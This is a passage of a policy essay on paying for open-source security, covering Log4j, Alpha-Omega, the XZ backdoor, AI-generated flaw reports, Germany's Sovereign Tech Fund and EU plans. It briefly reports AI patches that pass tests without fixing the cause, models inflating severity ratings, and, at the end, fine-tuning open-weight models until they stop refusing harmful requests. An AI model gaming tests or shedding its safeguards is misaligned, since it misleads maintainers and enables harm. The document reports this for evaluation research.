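Volunteers maintained Log4j, much as they had OpenSSL. Tech Newsday noted that the developers of such components often have neither the time nor the financial incentive to look for flaws or respond to reports. Companies also struggled to find their copies of Log4j, which often sat several layers deep inside other programs. Jim Zemlin told VentureBeat that the number of small reusable components had grown dramatically since Heartbleed, creating complexity that was extremely difficult to manage. A fund that chose a handful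 of neglected projects, as the CII had done, would have needed some luck to include Log4j.

The White House called a meeting on open-source security in January 2022. Four months later, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF presented a ten-part plan, *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (OpenSSF, 2022), which would cost $147.9 million over two years. By comparison, the CII had raised about $5.5 million over three years.

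The largest part was a programme of outside audits. OpenSSF wanted $11 million to audit 50 critical projects in the first year, then $42 million a year to audit 200. That is a little over $200,000 per project, including the cost of fixing what the auditors found. The two years of audits made up more than a third of the budget. The programme would have come close to routine scrutiny, since the auditors would have returned every year.

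Another $15 million in the first year, and $11 million a year after that, would have paid for scanning tools and for experts to help maintainers confirm flaws and check repairs. The goal was to cover 10,000 projects eventually.

Eric Brewer of Google said in the plan that the industry was fairly good at finding defects but that "we usually struggle to get them fixed". Only one part of the budget was mainly for repair. It would have funded an emergency team of 30 to 40 developers, whom projects could call on after a report of a serious defect, at a cost of $5.8 million over two years, about 4% of the total.

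Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged a little over $30 million, about a fifth of the sum, according to Help Net Security's *A 10-point plan to improve the security of open source software*. The grants that followed were closer in scale to the pledge than to the plan. Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation's main programme for such grants, had given out just over $20 million by March 2026. The plan had called for 200 audits a year, but Alpha-Omega completed about 60 audits and other engagements in 2025.

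Companies were willing to spend despite the shortfall. In an informal poll that Help Net Security reported, OpenSSF's stakeholders put their existing spending at over $110 million. The shared plan may have attracted much less because a company that spends its own money can direct it to the software it uses most.

### Alpha-Omega

Google and Microsoft founded Alpha-Omega in February 2022 with a joint grant of $5 million. Its "Alpha" part pays for security staff and expert help at a few critical projects. Its "Omega" part set out to run automated checks on at least 10,000 widely used projects and pass the important results to their maintainers.

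The work is split this way because of cost. An engineer who stays with one project gets to know its code and its people, and can check new releases as they come out. But hiring one engineer for each of 10,000 projects, at $100,000 a year each, would cost $1 billion a year. Automated checks are shallower but much cheaper.

In its first year Alpha-Omega funded work at Node.js, the Eclipse Foundation, the Python Software Foundation and the Rust Foundation, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. These organisations look after programming languages and tools that many other projects build on, so improving them reaches far more software than improving a single library would. In 2023 the programme made ten grants to eight organisations. By 2025 it was spending $5.8 million on 14 projects, an average of about $414,000 each.

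With Alpha-Omega's help, the Rust Foundation introduced Trusted Publishing, which has developers upload packages with credentials that expire quickly instead of long-lived passwords, so a thief has little time to use a stolen credential. In a statement published by the Linux Foundation (2026), Amazon's Mark Ryland also credited Alpha-Omega with enabling critical fixes in Node.js and in PyPI, the site that distributes Python packages.

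These results come from the programme and its donors, and nobody has independently studied Alpha-Omega as Walden studied OpenSSL. OpenSSF reported 52 repaired vulnerabilities from focused work on critical projects in 2025, which was a respectable number at the time but would soon look small because of AI tools.

### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with almost every Linux system. In 2022 Lasse Collin, who maintained it practically alone, told the project's mailing list that long-term mental health problems had limited the work, and reminded readers that it was an unpaid hobby. Unfamiliar accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful patches since late 2021, and Collin gradually gave this person the right to publish releases.

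In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ containing a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ and reported the backdoor on 29 March. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new version.

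This happened almost exactly ten years after Heartbleed. The backdoor worked through OpenSSH, one of the first projects to receive CII money. OpenSSH's own code was sound, but some Linux distributions had modified it in a way that made it load part of XZ, a small program that a decade of funding had missed.

An audit might well have missed the backdoor too, because Jia Tan hid parts of it in test files and in the packaged release, outside the code a reviewer would normally read. OpenSSL had reduced the risk of accidents after Heartbleed by adding a second reviewer, but in XZ's case the second reviewer was the attacker.

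Paying Collin might have helped, because a maintainer with a salary and a trusted colleague has less reason to accept a stranger's offer. But a fund would first have had to notice the project, and someone would still have had to find out who the new colleague was.

### Better reports and the grants of March 2026

Maintainers had been receiving AI-written flaw reports for some time, and most of the early ones were worthless. Language models then improved, and their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Better reports helped maintainers find real flaws but also added to their work, because each valid report needs a patch and can't simply be discarded.

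On 17 March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, largely to help maintainers cope with flaws found by automated tools. That was more than half of what Alpha-Omega had granted in its first four years. Amazon's share was $2.5 million.

Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google's parent company owns Google DeepMind, so the seven donors belong to five corporate groups. Several sell the models that people use to produce the reports, which gives them a reason to pay that the average user of a free library doesn't have.

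Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He thought OpenSSF could help because it had people who could work with projects on triage.

### Counting what maintainers fixed

Three weeks after the grants, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source maintainers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

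| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without an outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the possible flaws. Even after they confirmed a flaw, Anthropic often didn't report it straight away. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic also says it has held back real ones for lack of capacity. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that its teams consider how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more.

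Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted fewer fixes using Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had marked 217 findings as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Using Anthropic's figure of 629 fixes, the share is 12%.

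*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the difference. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while Garrity used only the entries with the status "fixed".

The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity reports that he found 442 CVEs crediting Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. He also emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. But Anthropic's own total of patched flaws rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 that Garrity quoted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

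Even on Anthropic's figures, repair is falling behind. On 22 May, according to a page that Openwall (2026) quoted, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days it reported about 21 more flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three a day. The number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The share of flaws that were patched had doubled by November and should keep rising, because many of the reports were only weeks old and a patch takes time to write, test and release. But the number of unpatched flaws will keep growing until maintainers patch them as fast as Anthropic reports new ones.

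Some of the reports in that queue don't need a patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November, curl had published 34 of them. Stenberg had rejected 19 of those 34 as not being vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity, and had nine left to assess.

This is hard to reconcile with the 94% of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. Part of the explanation is that the firms check whether a bug is real, while a maintainer has to decide whether it puts users at risk. Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainer won't fix it because ordinary use of the program never reaches it. Curl may also be an unusually hard case, since people had already searched its code heavily and had probably found the easy flaws.

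The models also exaggerate severity. According to Garrity, among findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. On 26 October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. Anyone who finds such a flaw now has to post it publicly, where other people can help sort it.

### What the searches found in OpenSSL

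All this might suggest that the AI companies should search less until maintainers catch up. OpenSSL's experience is a good argument against that.

AISLE, a company that searches code with AI, found all 12 of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in January 2026. OpenSSL adopted AISLE's suggested repairs for five of them. AISLE also reported six defects that OpenSSL fixed before the code reached any release. It found five of the seven vulnerabilities that OpenSSL patched in April, according to AISLE (2026).

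Thai Duong of the security firm Calif, working with Claude and Anthropic's researchers, found the most serious flaw in the June release. A specially made signed message could crash a program that checked it, and might let an attacker run code. OpenSSL (2026) listed every supported version as vulnerable, back to 1.0.2, which first appeared in 2015, so the flaw had probably been there for about a decade. Three audits and years of fuzzing and two-person reviews had not caught it in that time.

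OpenSSL released the repair six weeks after Duong's report, but users of the two oldest versions could get it only with a premium support contract. More patches followed in the autumn, including 16 in one release on 1 December (Linuxiac, *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

OpenSSL still had flaws this old after so much attention, so projects that never had a grant or an audit presumably have more. By November Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 open-source projects. As far as one can tell, nobody had paid for a serious search of most of them. Omega's goal of checking thousands of small projects now looks affordable.

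Pausing the search wouldn't keep the flaws secret, either. Between 12 March and 28 May, four people separately reported the same OpenSSL flaw, which let attackers forge certain encrypted messages. AISLE and Anthropic found another flaw 63 days apart, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits both. If four well-meaning searchers can find the same flaw in eleven weeks, an attacker with similar tools can find it too. This makes searching more urgent and makes it more dangerous to leave a known flaw waiting for repair.

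Whether more reports make users safer depends largely on how well a project can sort them. Suppose a project can repair ten flaws a month and receives ten reports, so it repairs them all, mild or severe. Then AI tools bring it 100 reports a month. It can still repair only ten flaws, but it can pick the ten worst, so its users are better off even though 90 reports go unanswered. If reading 100 reports takes so much time that the project repairs only three flaws, its users may well be worse off than before. The exaggerated severity ratings matter so much because a rating is nearly useless for picking the worst flaws when a model rates nine reports in ten as high or critical.

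Searching for flaws is now cheap enough for a company to give away. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which offers free periodic scans to any project that signs up. In 2012 no customer would pay for regular checks of OpenSSL's new code. A project can now get something similar for free, for as long as Anthropic chooses to provide it, but its maintainers have to judge the results themselves.

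### Paying for triage and repair

In May 2026, Alpha-Omega began paying for more people to do that work. By late 2026, its Security Engineers in Residence programme had 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems, including Rust, PHP, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. Organisations that already maintain the software hire the engineers, and Alpha-Omega covers the cost. The engineers check findings before maintainers see them, help to write fixes and step in when reports surge. Because a known organisation employs them, a tired maintainer can accept their help at much less risk than Collin took.

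Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* projects that the engineers will handle about 7,300 findings in six months, which is about 11 per engineer per week. The projection is based on two-week surveys and counts findings that engineers only sorted the same as those they repaired, so the number of repairs could be much lower.

Sorting reports may be most of the work for a small project. Ulises Gascón, who wrote a guide for maintainers facing their first private report, thinks the fix usually takes less effort than deciding whether the report is valid and whether it concerns something the project promised to protect. Jacob Finkelman, the engineer at the Rust Foundation, recommends writing one sentence about what the software is and isn't for, so that scanners and maintainers can determine whether a report matters.

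The best-documented case is Drupal, a free system for building websites. Alpha-Omega paid for part-time developers, reviewers and infrastructure engineers to work alongside its volunteer security team. Drupal published 256 security advisories (public notices of flaws, usually with a fix) from June to October 2026, compared with 250 in the previous 30 months, according to its *256 Advisories in Five Months* (2026). The monthly count rose from about 8 early in the year to 106 in October.

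Even without the grant, Drupal's volunteers would have published more advisories than usual, because the reports were coming in anyway. But it is unlikely that they could have published 13 times their usual number.

Other groups try to reduce the load before it reaches maintainers. GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, removes duplicate findings and sends maintainers patches in batches. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that by June Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. The Linux Foundation started a similar coalition, Akrites, with a shared incident response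 team of the kind OpenSSF had asked for in its 2022 plan.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested whether AI models could also write the patches in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026). They gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, and counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. Both models seldom succeeded. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit the flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

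Six vulnerabilities is a small sample, the authors chose hard ones, and both companies have since released stronger models. OpenSSL's use of AISLE's repairs shows that AI-suggested patches can be good enough for demanding maintainers, though the maintainers still had to read them. People write incomplete patches too. One of the four flaws that OpenSSL announced on 24 November existed because OpenSSL's own September repair was incomplete, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026).

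A patch also has to go into a release, and somebody has to prepare a release for each version the project supports. In November, about a week after Drupal published its figures, news came that it was cutting security support for each minor release to eight months. Sites now have roughly two months to upgrade once the next version appears. Abbas (2026), in *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain*, attributes this to the rising number of vulnerability reports and to shrinking funds for managing releases. Alpha-Omega's grant had paid for people to deal with the reports while the money for routine release work was running down.

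## 2022 to 2026: Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund and public contracts for maintenance

In 2022, soon after the Log4j flaw, Germany's economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund to pay for the upkeep of free software with tax money. It placed the fund at SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation. The fund signs contracts rather than giving grants. Each project agrees to do specified work, and the state pays for it. According to *Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026), the contracts start at €50,000, have no upper limit and run for 6 to 24 months.

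OpenSSL also relied on contracts for income before Heartbleed, but its customers had little reason to pay for maintenance that would help their competitors too. A government doesn't have this problem, because it has no competitors in the market and can make all the firms in its country contribute through taxes. Firms in other countries still benefit without paying. The data-transfer program curl, one of the first projects the fund paid, has over twenty billion installations, and most of them must be outside Germany.

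### What the fund buys

The fund looks for software that other software is built on, such as programming-language libraries, package managers and encryption tools. It doesn't pay for prototypes, and in 2025 it didn't accept apps for end users. The rules in the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund* also exclude work that another public body already funds.

Reviewers ask how widely other programs use the project, how much sectors such as health care and energy rely on it, and how the public would benefit. They also check whether the project lacks other funding, whether the plan is realistic, and whether the applicants have the skills to carry it out and the support of the project's community.

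The fund's initial review can last ten weeks. Fund staff and the applicants then spend up to eight weeks defining the work and consulting outside experts, and legal checks and the contract can take another eight. The whole process can take about six months. The Heartbleed code reached users ten weeks after it entered OpenSSL, so a contract could have paid someone to check the code before release only if the contract had already been in place.

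Under its contract with curl, for example, the fund paid developers to classify and resolve a backlog of 122 known bugs. They also added options for newer versions of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Progress on the backlog is easy to check because anyone can count the bugs that remain on the list. Clearing a backlog is also dull work that volunteers tend to put off.

But a list of known bugs would not have included Heartbleed before someone found it. To find undiscovered flaws, a contract has to pay for a search, and some of the fund's contracts do. For example, the fund paid the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, for security audits and other work. The table lists the work in five of the contracts and some of the measures Domenech Burin proposes for judging it.

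| Project | Contracted work | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Clear a backlog of 122 known bugs | Issues closed, time to resolve an issue |
| Python Package Index (PyPI) | Add features to the site that distributes Python packages | Commits, proposed changes, signs of good security practice |
| Fortran | Modernise the compiler and package manager of a language used in science | Time to first response, time to resolve an issue |
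| RubyGems | Make the Ruby package site more reliable and reduce repetitive work | New issues, time to resolve an issue |
| OpenJS Foundation | Audits, security training, shared infrastructure, safer releases | CVEs disclosed, commits to security guidance and tools |

All five contracts have an end date, so they are not ideal for routine scrutiny. A project can get another contract, as PyPI did in late 2025 for systematic security analysis. Until then, nobody is required to keep checking new releases, and the checks may stop unless the earlier contract produced a tool or habit that lets them continue with little work.

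### From fund to agency

Domenech Burin reports that the fund had provided €39 million to more than 110 projects by November 2026. That is about €355,000 per project and a little under €10 million a year. The total is roughly twice what Alpha-Omega, which is backed by some of the world's richest companies, had given out by March 2026.

An earlier paper by the same author gives a different number of projects, 187. The counts may differ because one contract can cover several pieces of software, as the OpenJS contract did.

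In November 2024 the fund became part of a new Sovereign Tech Agency, a subsidiary of SPRIND. The agency explained that the word "fund" no longer described everything it did, though the fund remained its main programme. It also runs a fellowship, which pays individual developers, and a resilience programme for preventing and repairing vulnerabilities. In early 2026 the agency was inviting firms to bid for work under the resilience programme.

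These additions address two weaknesses of contracts for named work. Maintainers spend much of the week on tasks nobody can list in advance, such as answering questions and reading other people's changes, and a fellowship can pay for that work. The resilience programme can pay people to look for flaws nobody has found yet.

### Estimating what the money changed

The most careful evidence on the fund comes from *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), a thesis by one of the agency's own data scientists. The thesis covers four projects from the fund's pilot round, which together had 12 repositories (online stores of a program's code and its history). Five belonged to PyPI, three to RubyGems, three to Fortran and one to curl.

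Walden's study of OpenSSL had no comparison group. Domenech Burin compared the funded repositories with 62 similar ones that the fund had not paid.

To find them, Domenech Burin started with OpenSSF's data on a million heavily used projects, then used a matching program to select repositories similar to the funded ones in popularity, in how much other software depended on them and in whether a company owned them. Matching removed about three-quarters of the average difference between the two groups, although they still differed somewhat in popularity.

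The next step was to estimate what would have happened in the funded repositories without the money, using a method called synthetic control. Suppose a project makes 100 commits a quarter before its contract and 250 afterwards. Some of the rise might have happened anyway. No single unfunded project has the same history, but a weighted average of 60% of project A's commits and 40% of project B's might have closely matched the funded project's for years before the contract. If that average rises from 100 to 110 after the contract begins, the contract's estimated effect is 250 − 110 = 140 commits a quarter.

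Domenech Burin used a generalised version that can handle many repositories whose contracts started on different dates. It first finds ups and downs shared by the unfunded repositories, such as a year in which they all slumped. It then measures how strongly each funded repository followed those patterns before its contract started, and extends the patterns to predict that repository's figures for the quarters afterwards. The estimated effect is the average gap between the actual and predicted figures.

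The calculation uses logarithms so that a few very busy repositories don't dominate the result. For an estimate δ, the percentage change is (e^δ − 1) × 100. For commits, δ is 0.8912, so the funded repositories had about 2.44 times (e^0.8912) as many commits as predicted, an increase of 144%. Domenech Burin gives the percentages for the top four rows of this table, and the other three are calculated with the same formula.

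| Outcome | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues (bug reports, requests and other tasks) | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| New proposed changes | +138% | 0.038 |
| Merged changes (proposals accepted into the code) | +176% | 0.040 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the money had done nothing. Only the top four effects are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

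Domenech Burin tested seven outcomes, which raises the chance that at least one would pass the significance threshold by luck. A strict correction divides the threshold by seven, to about 0.007. New issues and commits would still pass, but new and merged changes would not.

Releases matter because users get little from a repair until it reaches one. Their number fell by an estimated 'almost half', and although that result is labelled "not significant", the evidence for it is only slightly weaker than the evidence that merged changes rose. The fall may not be real, because the model predicted releases poorly even before the funding began. If it is real, the developers may have been saving up larger releases, or the contracted work may have kept them from preparing any.

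### More work by the same people

The study's clearest finding is that paid projects made more commits. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since they had signed contracts to do the work.

The number of contributors to the German-funded projects barely changed. OpenSSL's tripled after Heartbleed, but the worldwide scandal attracted volunteers, while the German contracts mostly gave existing developers more time. That helps if they are overworked, but a project that relied on two people before its contract probably still does.

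A rise in new issues is harder to interpret, because it can mean that users are taking an interest or that the backlog is growing. Developers also open issues to track planned work, so a project with a contract might open more because it has more to do. Suppose a project used to open 20 issues a quarter and close 20. If both estimates in the table were exactly right, it would now open about 70 and close about 45, and its backlog would grow by about 25 every quarter. The estimate for closed issues is too uncertain to say whether this happened.

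Domenech Burin suggests that closing issues and attracting contributors may be jobs for the agency's other programmes rather than the fund. This is reasonable for contributors but less convincing for closed issues, because closing them was the main purpose of the curl contract. But curl is only one of the 12 repositories, so an average across all of them is almost no evidence of whether its contract worked.

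Readers have other reasons to be cautious about the results. Domenech Burin, the author, works for the agency whose programme the study evaluates, although the code for repeating the analysis is public. The confidence intervals are wide, and Domenech Burin recommends treating the estimates as showing the direction of the effect rather than its precise size. The study's twelve repositories come from only four projects, which makes them a weaker sample than twelve unrelated repositories would be.

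The paper also contains some figures that can't be right. It reports 54 quarters before the funding, using data from 2015 onwards, but only about 46 quarters passed between the start of 2015 and the middle of 2026. Two of the error figures in the text also differ from the paper's table. These mistakes don't overturn the results, but they are a reason to want a second study.

The choice of comparison projects is probably a bigger problem. A project that applies for a contract has people with a plan and the energy to carry it out, so it might have become busier even without the money. Domenech Burin would have preferred to use shortlisted projects that the agency couldn't afford, but those projects had not agreed to let researchers use their data.

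Other funding may also explain some of the activity that the study credits to Germany. Alpha-Omega, backed by Google and Microsoft, began paying for work at the Python Software Foundation in 2022. The foundation runs PyPI, which accounts for five of the 12 funded repositories.

None of the seven outcomes measures security. A developer can make 144% more commits and introduce a Heartbleed in one of them.

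### Why impact is hard to measure

The agency's earlier evaluations, starting with the Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023), relied on interviews and projects' self-reports. The German government now wants its spending tied more closely to measurable results, which puts pressure on the agency to produce numbers. In the companion paper of November 2026, Domenech Burin explains why good numbers are hard to get.

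One obstacle is deciding what to count. An open-source project is partly a set of repositories and partly a community, and the two don't always have the same boundaries. Much of what matters never appears in a repository. Developers discuss problems on mailing lists and in chat groups, and many projects handle vulnerability reports in private until they have a patch.

Even accurate measurements can be ambiguous. A rise in CVEs may mean that people are searching harder, as happened with OpenSSL after 2014, and a project with fewer commits may be dying or may have automated a chore. The agency therefore talks to the maintainers and then chooses measures that suit each contract's purpose. This makes each evaluation fairer, but makes it harder to compare contracts or add up results across the fund.

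Maintainers may not speak freely, either. They know that the person asking about results works for the organisation that pays them, and they may hope for another contract. Domenech Burin found that a question about a project's long-term health could sound to maintainers like a demand to prove that they had done the work.

The most reliable way to measure the fund's effect would be to award contracts at random in an experiment. Domenech Burin thinks this is unlikely because the agency has to choose projects by expert judgement and within a budget. The agency could still draw lots among the last few applicants when several are equally good and it can't afford them all. That would give a small but unbiased comparison, though it would take years to produce enough cases.

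Both papers depend on ecosyste.ms, a free collection of data on open-source projects, which is itself underfunded and relies on a single maintainer. The agency worked with that maintainer on new tools, including one that searches a project's history for the dates when it adopted or dropped security practices. This could eventually help the evaluation measure security more directly, although a project can follow good practices and still have serious flaws.

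### The campaign for a European fund

Germany pays for software that the whole of Europe uses, so other European countries can leave the funding to Germany, just as the firms let someone else pay for the code review. The think tank OpenForum Europe proposed a joint fund and argued that politicians were drawn to building new software when the greater need was to maintain existing software.

In *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure*, a feasibility study published in July 2025, Gates, Tridgell and colleagues called for at least €350 million over seven years for a European fund. That is €50 million a year, about five times the German fund's average annual spending. They considered two ways to set it up. The EU could create a separate fund by law, which would be more visible and could raise more money. Or countries could pool contributions through an existing kind of EU body, which would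 need no new law and would keep more of the German fund's flexibility.

GitHub helped pay for the study, and a member of its policy team co-wrote it. GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, so it would benefit if somebody else paid to maintain more of that code. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the €350 million figure comes from people who wanted a fund.

In OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026), about 50 organisations, including Mercedes-Benz, Red Hat, Mozilla and GitHub, asked the EU to make the fund a priority in its 2028 to 2034 budget.

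The German agency and the Digital Commons consortium are already working on a pilot with French, Dutch and other German government bodies, and the EU and the agency share its cost. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands initiated the consortium, which was set up in October 2025 and can sign contracts and receive both EU and national money.

Until 30 November 2026, the Sovereign Tech Agency used its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* to invite developers anywhere in the world to name up to three projects they considered important. The survey was meant to help the partners design the pilot and set its priorities, not to take applications, so the pilot was still at an early stage in late 2026.

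### What the EU has committed

In June 2026 the European Commission published *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*, which includes a plan for an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument". The instrument would support the maintenance and security of essential software and give Europe the ability to fork projects. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would help list Europe's riskiest software dependencies.

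The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which decides which licences count as open source, had asked for a European version of the German fund. It marked the request as met, although the Commission used a different name. That seems premature for an instrument without a budget. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) welcomed the idea but noted that the Commission had given no further details.

The strategy contains several large sums, and it is easy to mistake one kind for another.

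| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| German fund, since 2022 | €39 million | Provided to projects |
| EU support for open source under the current budget | €800 million | Allocated, including for AI and chip designs |
| EU calls for the Open Internet Stack, 2026–27 | €41.3 million | Committed, mainly for developing and spreading software |
| Pilot of the EU fund | No figure given | Under way, with EU and German money |
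| Full EU fund | At least €350 million over seven years | Proposed by OpenForum Europe |
| Open Source Maintenance Instrument | No figure given | Planned by the Commission |
| All measures in the strategy | €2 billion over seven years | Estimated need, from public and private sources |

The €2 billion figure has caused the most confusion. Dries Buytaert, who created Drupal, described it as a pledge in *Europe turns to Open Source for independence* on dri.es. The Commission wrote only that the public and private sectors "will need" to mobilise that amount, and did not say how much would come from the EU.

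The European Commission also admits that the €800 million the EU spent on open source lacked a focus on keeping projects going in the long term. The EU has not yet committed a specific sum to the kind of maintenance that the German fund buys.

NGI Commons' *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026* (2026) reports that a Commission official listed the next steps under the strategy at a conference in Brussels in November. They included a catalogue of software, advice for public buyers and ENISA's work on risky dependencies, but the reported list does not mention the maintenance instrument. The Commission may want ENISA's list of risky dependencies first, since it would show where to spend the money.

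The strategy treats AI models separately. The Commission defines open source as software under a licence that meets the OSI's definition, which requires available source code and the right to modify it. Model weights are not source code, so it is unclear whether the maintenance instrument would cover testing models. Elsewhere in the strategy, the Commission backs the development of open-source AI models, "taking into account the appropriate safeguards", but doesn't explain what those safeguards are or who would check them.

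### Scale, politics and state influence

Buytaert's main complaint is that the funding is too small. Europe spends €264 billion a year, or about €720 million a day, on software and IT services, mostly from American companies. Even the full €2 billion, spread over seven years, would equal less than three days of that spending.

The comparison is imperfect because the bill pays for far more than maintenance. At €100,000 a year per person, the €50 million that OpenForum Europe wants would employ 500 people. OpenSSL's president asked for six people in 2014, so 500 would staff about 80 projects of that kind. Many more projects may need help, since Anthropic alone had reported flaws in 680 by November 2026. Dividing 500 people among those would leave fewer than one for each.

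Public money also depends on politics. Germany's parliament had not approved a 2025 budget before that year's election, and the agency warned applicants that decisions might take several months longer than usual. Experts cited in *Kein Moos für Open Source* (Menhard, 2026) say the government is neglecting its coalition agreement's promises on open source in the draft 2027 budget.

Germany has plenty of money for digital policy in general. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026), the parliament's budget committee approved €1.52 billion for the digital ministry, €72 million more than the government had proposed. The increase is nearly twice what the fund has provided since 2022.

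Corporate funding was no steadier than public funding once companies' pledges to the CII ran out. A signed government contract does protect a project's funding for up to two years, whatever happens in the next election.

Open Future questions whether public funding is fair, since companies profit from open-source software and have even less reason to contribute if governments maintain it for them. Several of the companies that signed OpenForum Europe's letter could afford to pay for a lot of maintenance. One reply is that companies already pay through taxes, which are harder to avoid than contributions to a voluntary fund. Gates and colleagues also want industry to share the cost, but they don't want the fund to depend on industry money.

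Governments may fund open source for reasons that maintainers don't share. The German programme has "sovereign" in its name, and the Commission wants Europe to have more say in the foundations that look after open-source projects. Officials could favour projects that serve industrial policy over dull but important libraries. A European capacity to fork projects could also divide the already scarce developers, as happened when the CII paid for two rival versions of the Network Time Protocol software.

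The German fund has some protection against this. Outside experts advise on selection, applicants need their community's backing, and the code must carry a free licence, which lets anyone inspect, reuse or fork it. Europe might keep the ability to fork projects as insurance without using it. An EU fund would need similar rules, and it would have to limit the influence of more governments.

Private donors can also influence a project. The Sovereign Tech Agency argues in *The engine room for digital sovereignty* that public money keeps shared software from being controlled by a few powerful companies. Alpha-Omega's donors include companies that sell the AI models now flooding maintainers with reports. A project with both public and private income can more easily refuse a condition from either source, if its maintainers have time to apply for both.

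Money from any source may not be enough. In a discussion at the November conference of the need to build skills and lasting ways to maintain software, Gemma Carolillo, a Commission official, said that "we cannot buy resilience". The German results fit that warning, since the contracts paid for a lot of work but brought in hardly any new people to continue it.

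## 2025 to 2026: who tests open-weight models, and who pays

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it, but few organisations do so thoroughly, and fewer do it more than once. Developers decide for themselves how much to test before they publish the weights. Governments test a few of the strongest models, and academics study the ones that suit their research.

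### Developers

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, is the broadest survey of current practice. It reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. (A family is a set of related models from one developer, often in several sizes.) It compares the testing of each family with four approaches it recommends, labelled PE1 to PE4. One family met all four, and most met none.

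In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluations mostly suit closed models, which people can use only through a service that the developer controls. The paper describes how people who download a model's weights can switch off any filter that came with it. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, until it stops refusing harmful requests or learns new harmful skills. An evaluation of the model as released gives little idea of what it can do after such changes.

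To find out, a tester has to fine-tune a copy for harm, as an attacker would, and measure how dangerous it becomes. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Stephen Casper also co-wrote the RAND review, so gpt-oss is probably the family that met all four standards, although the two papers may not apply the same test. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such testing is uncommon, and researchers still lack a rigorous way to estimate the worst that a tampered model could do.

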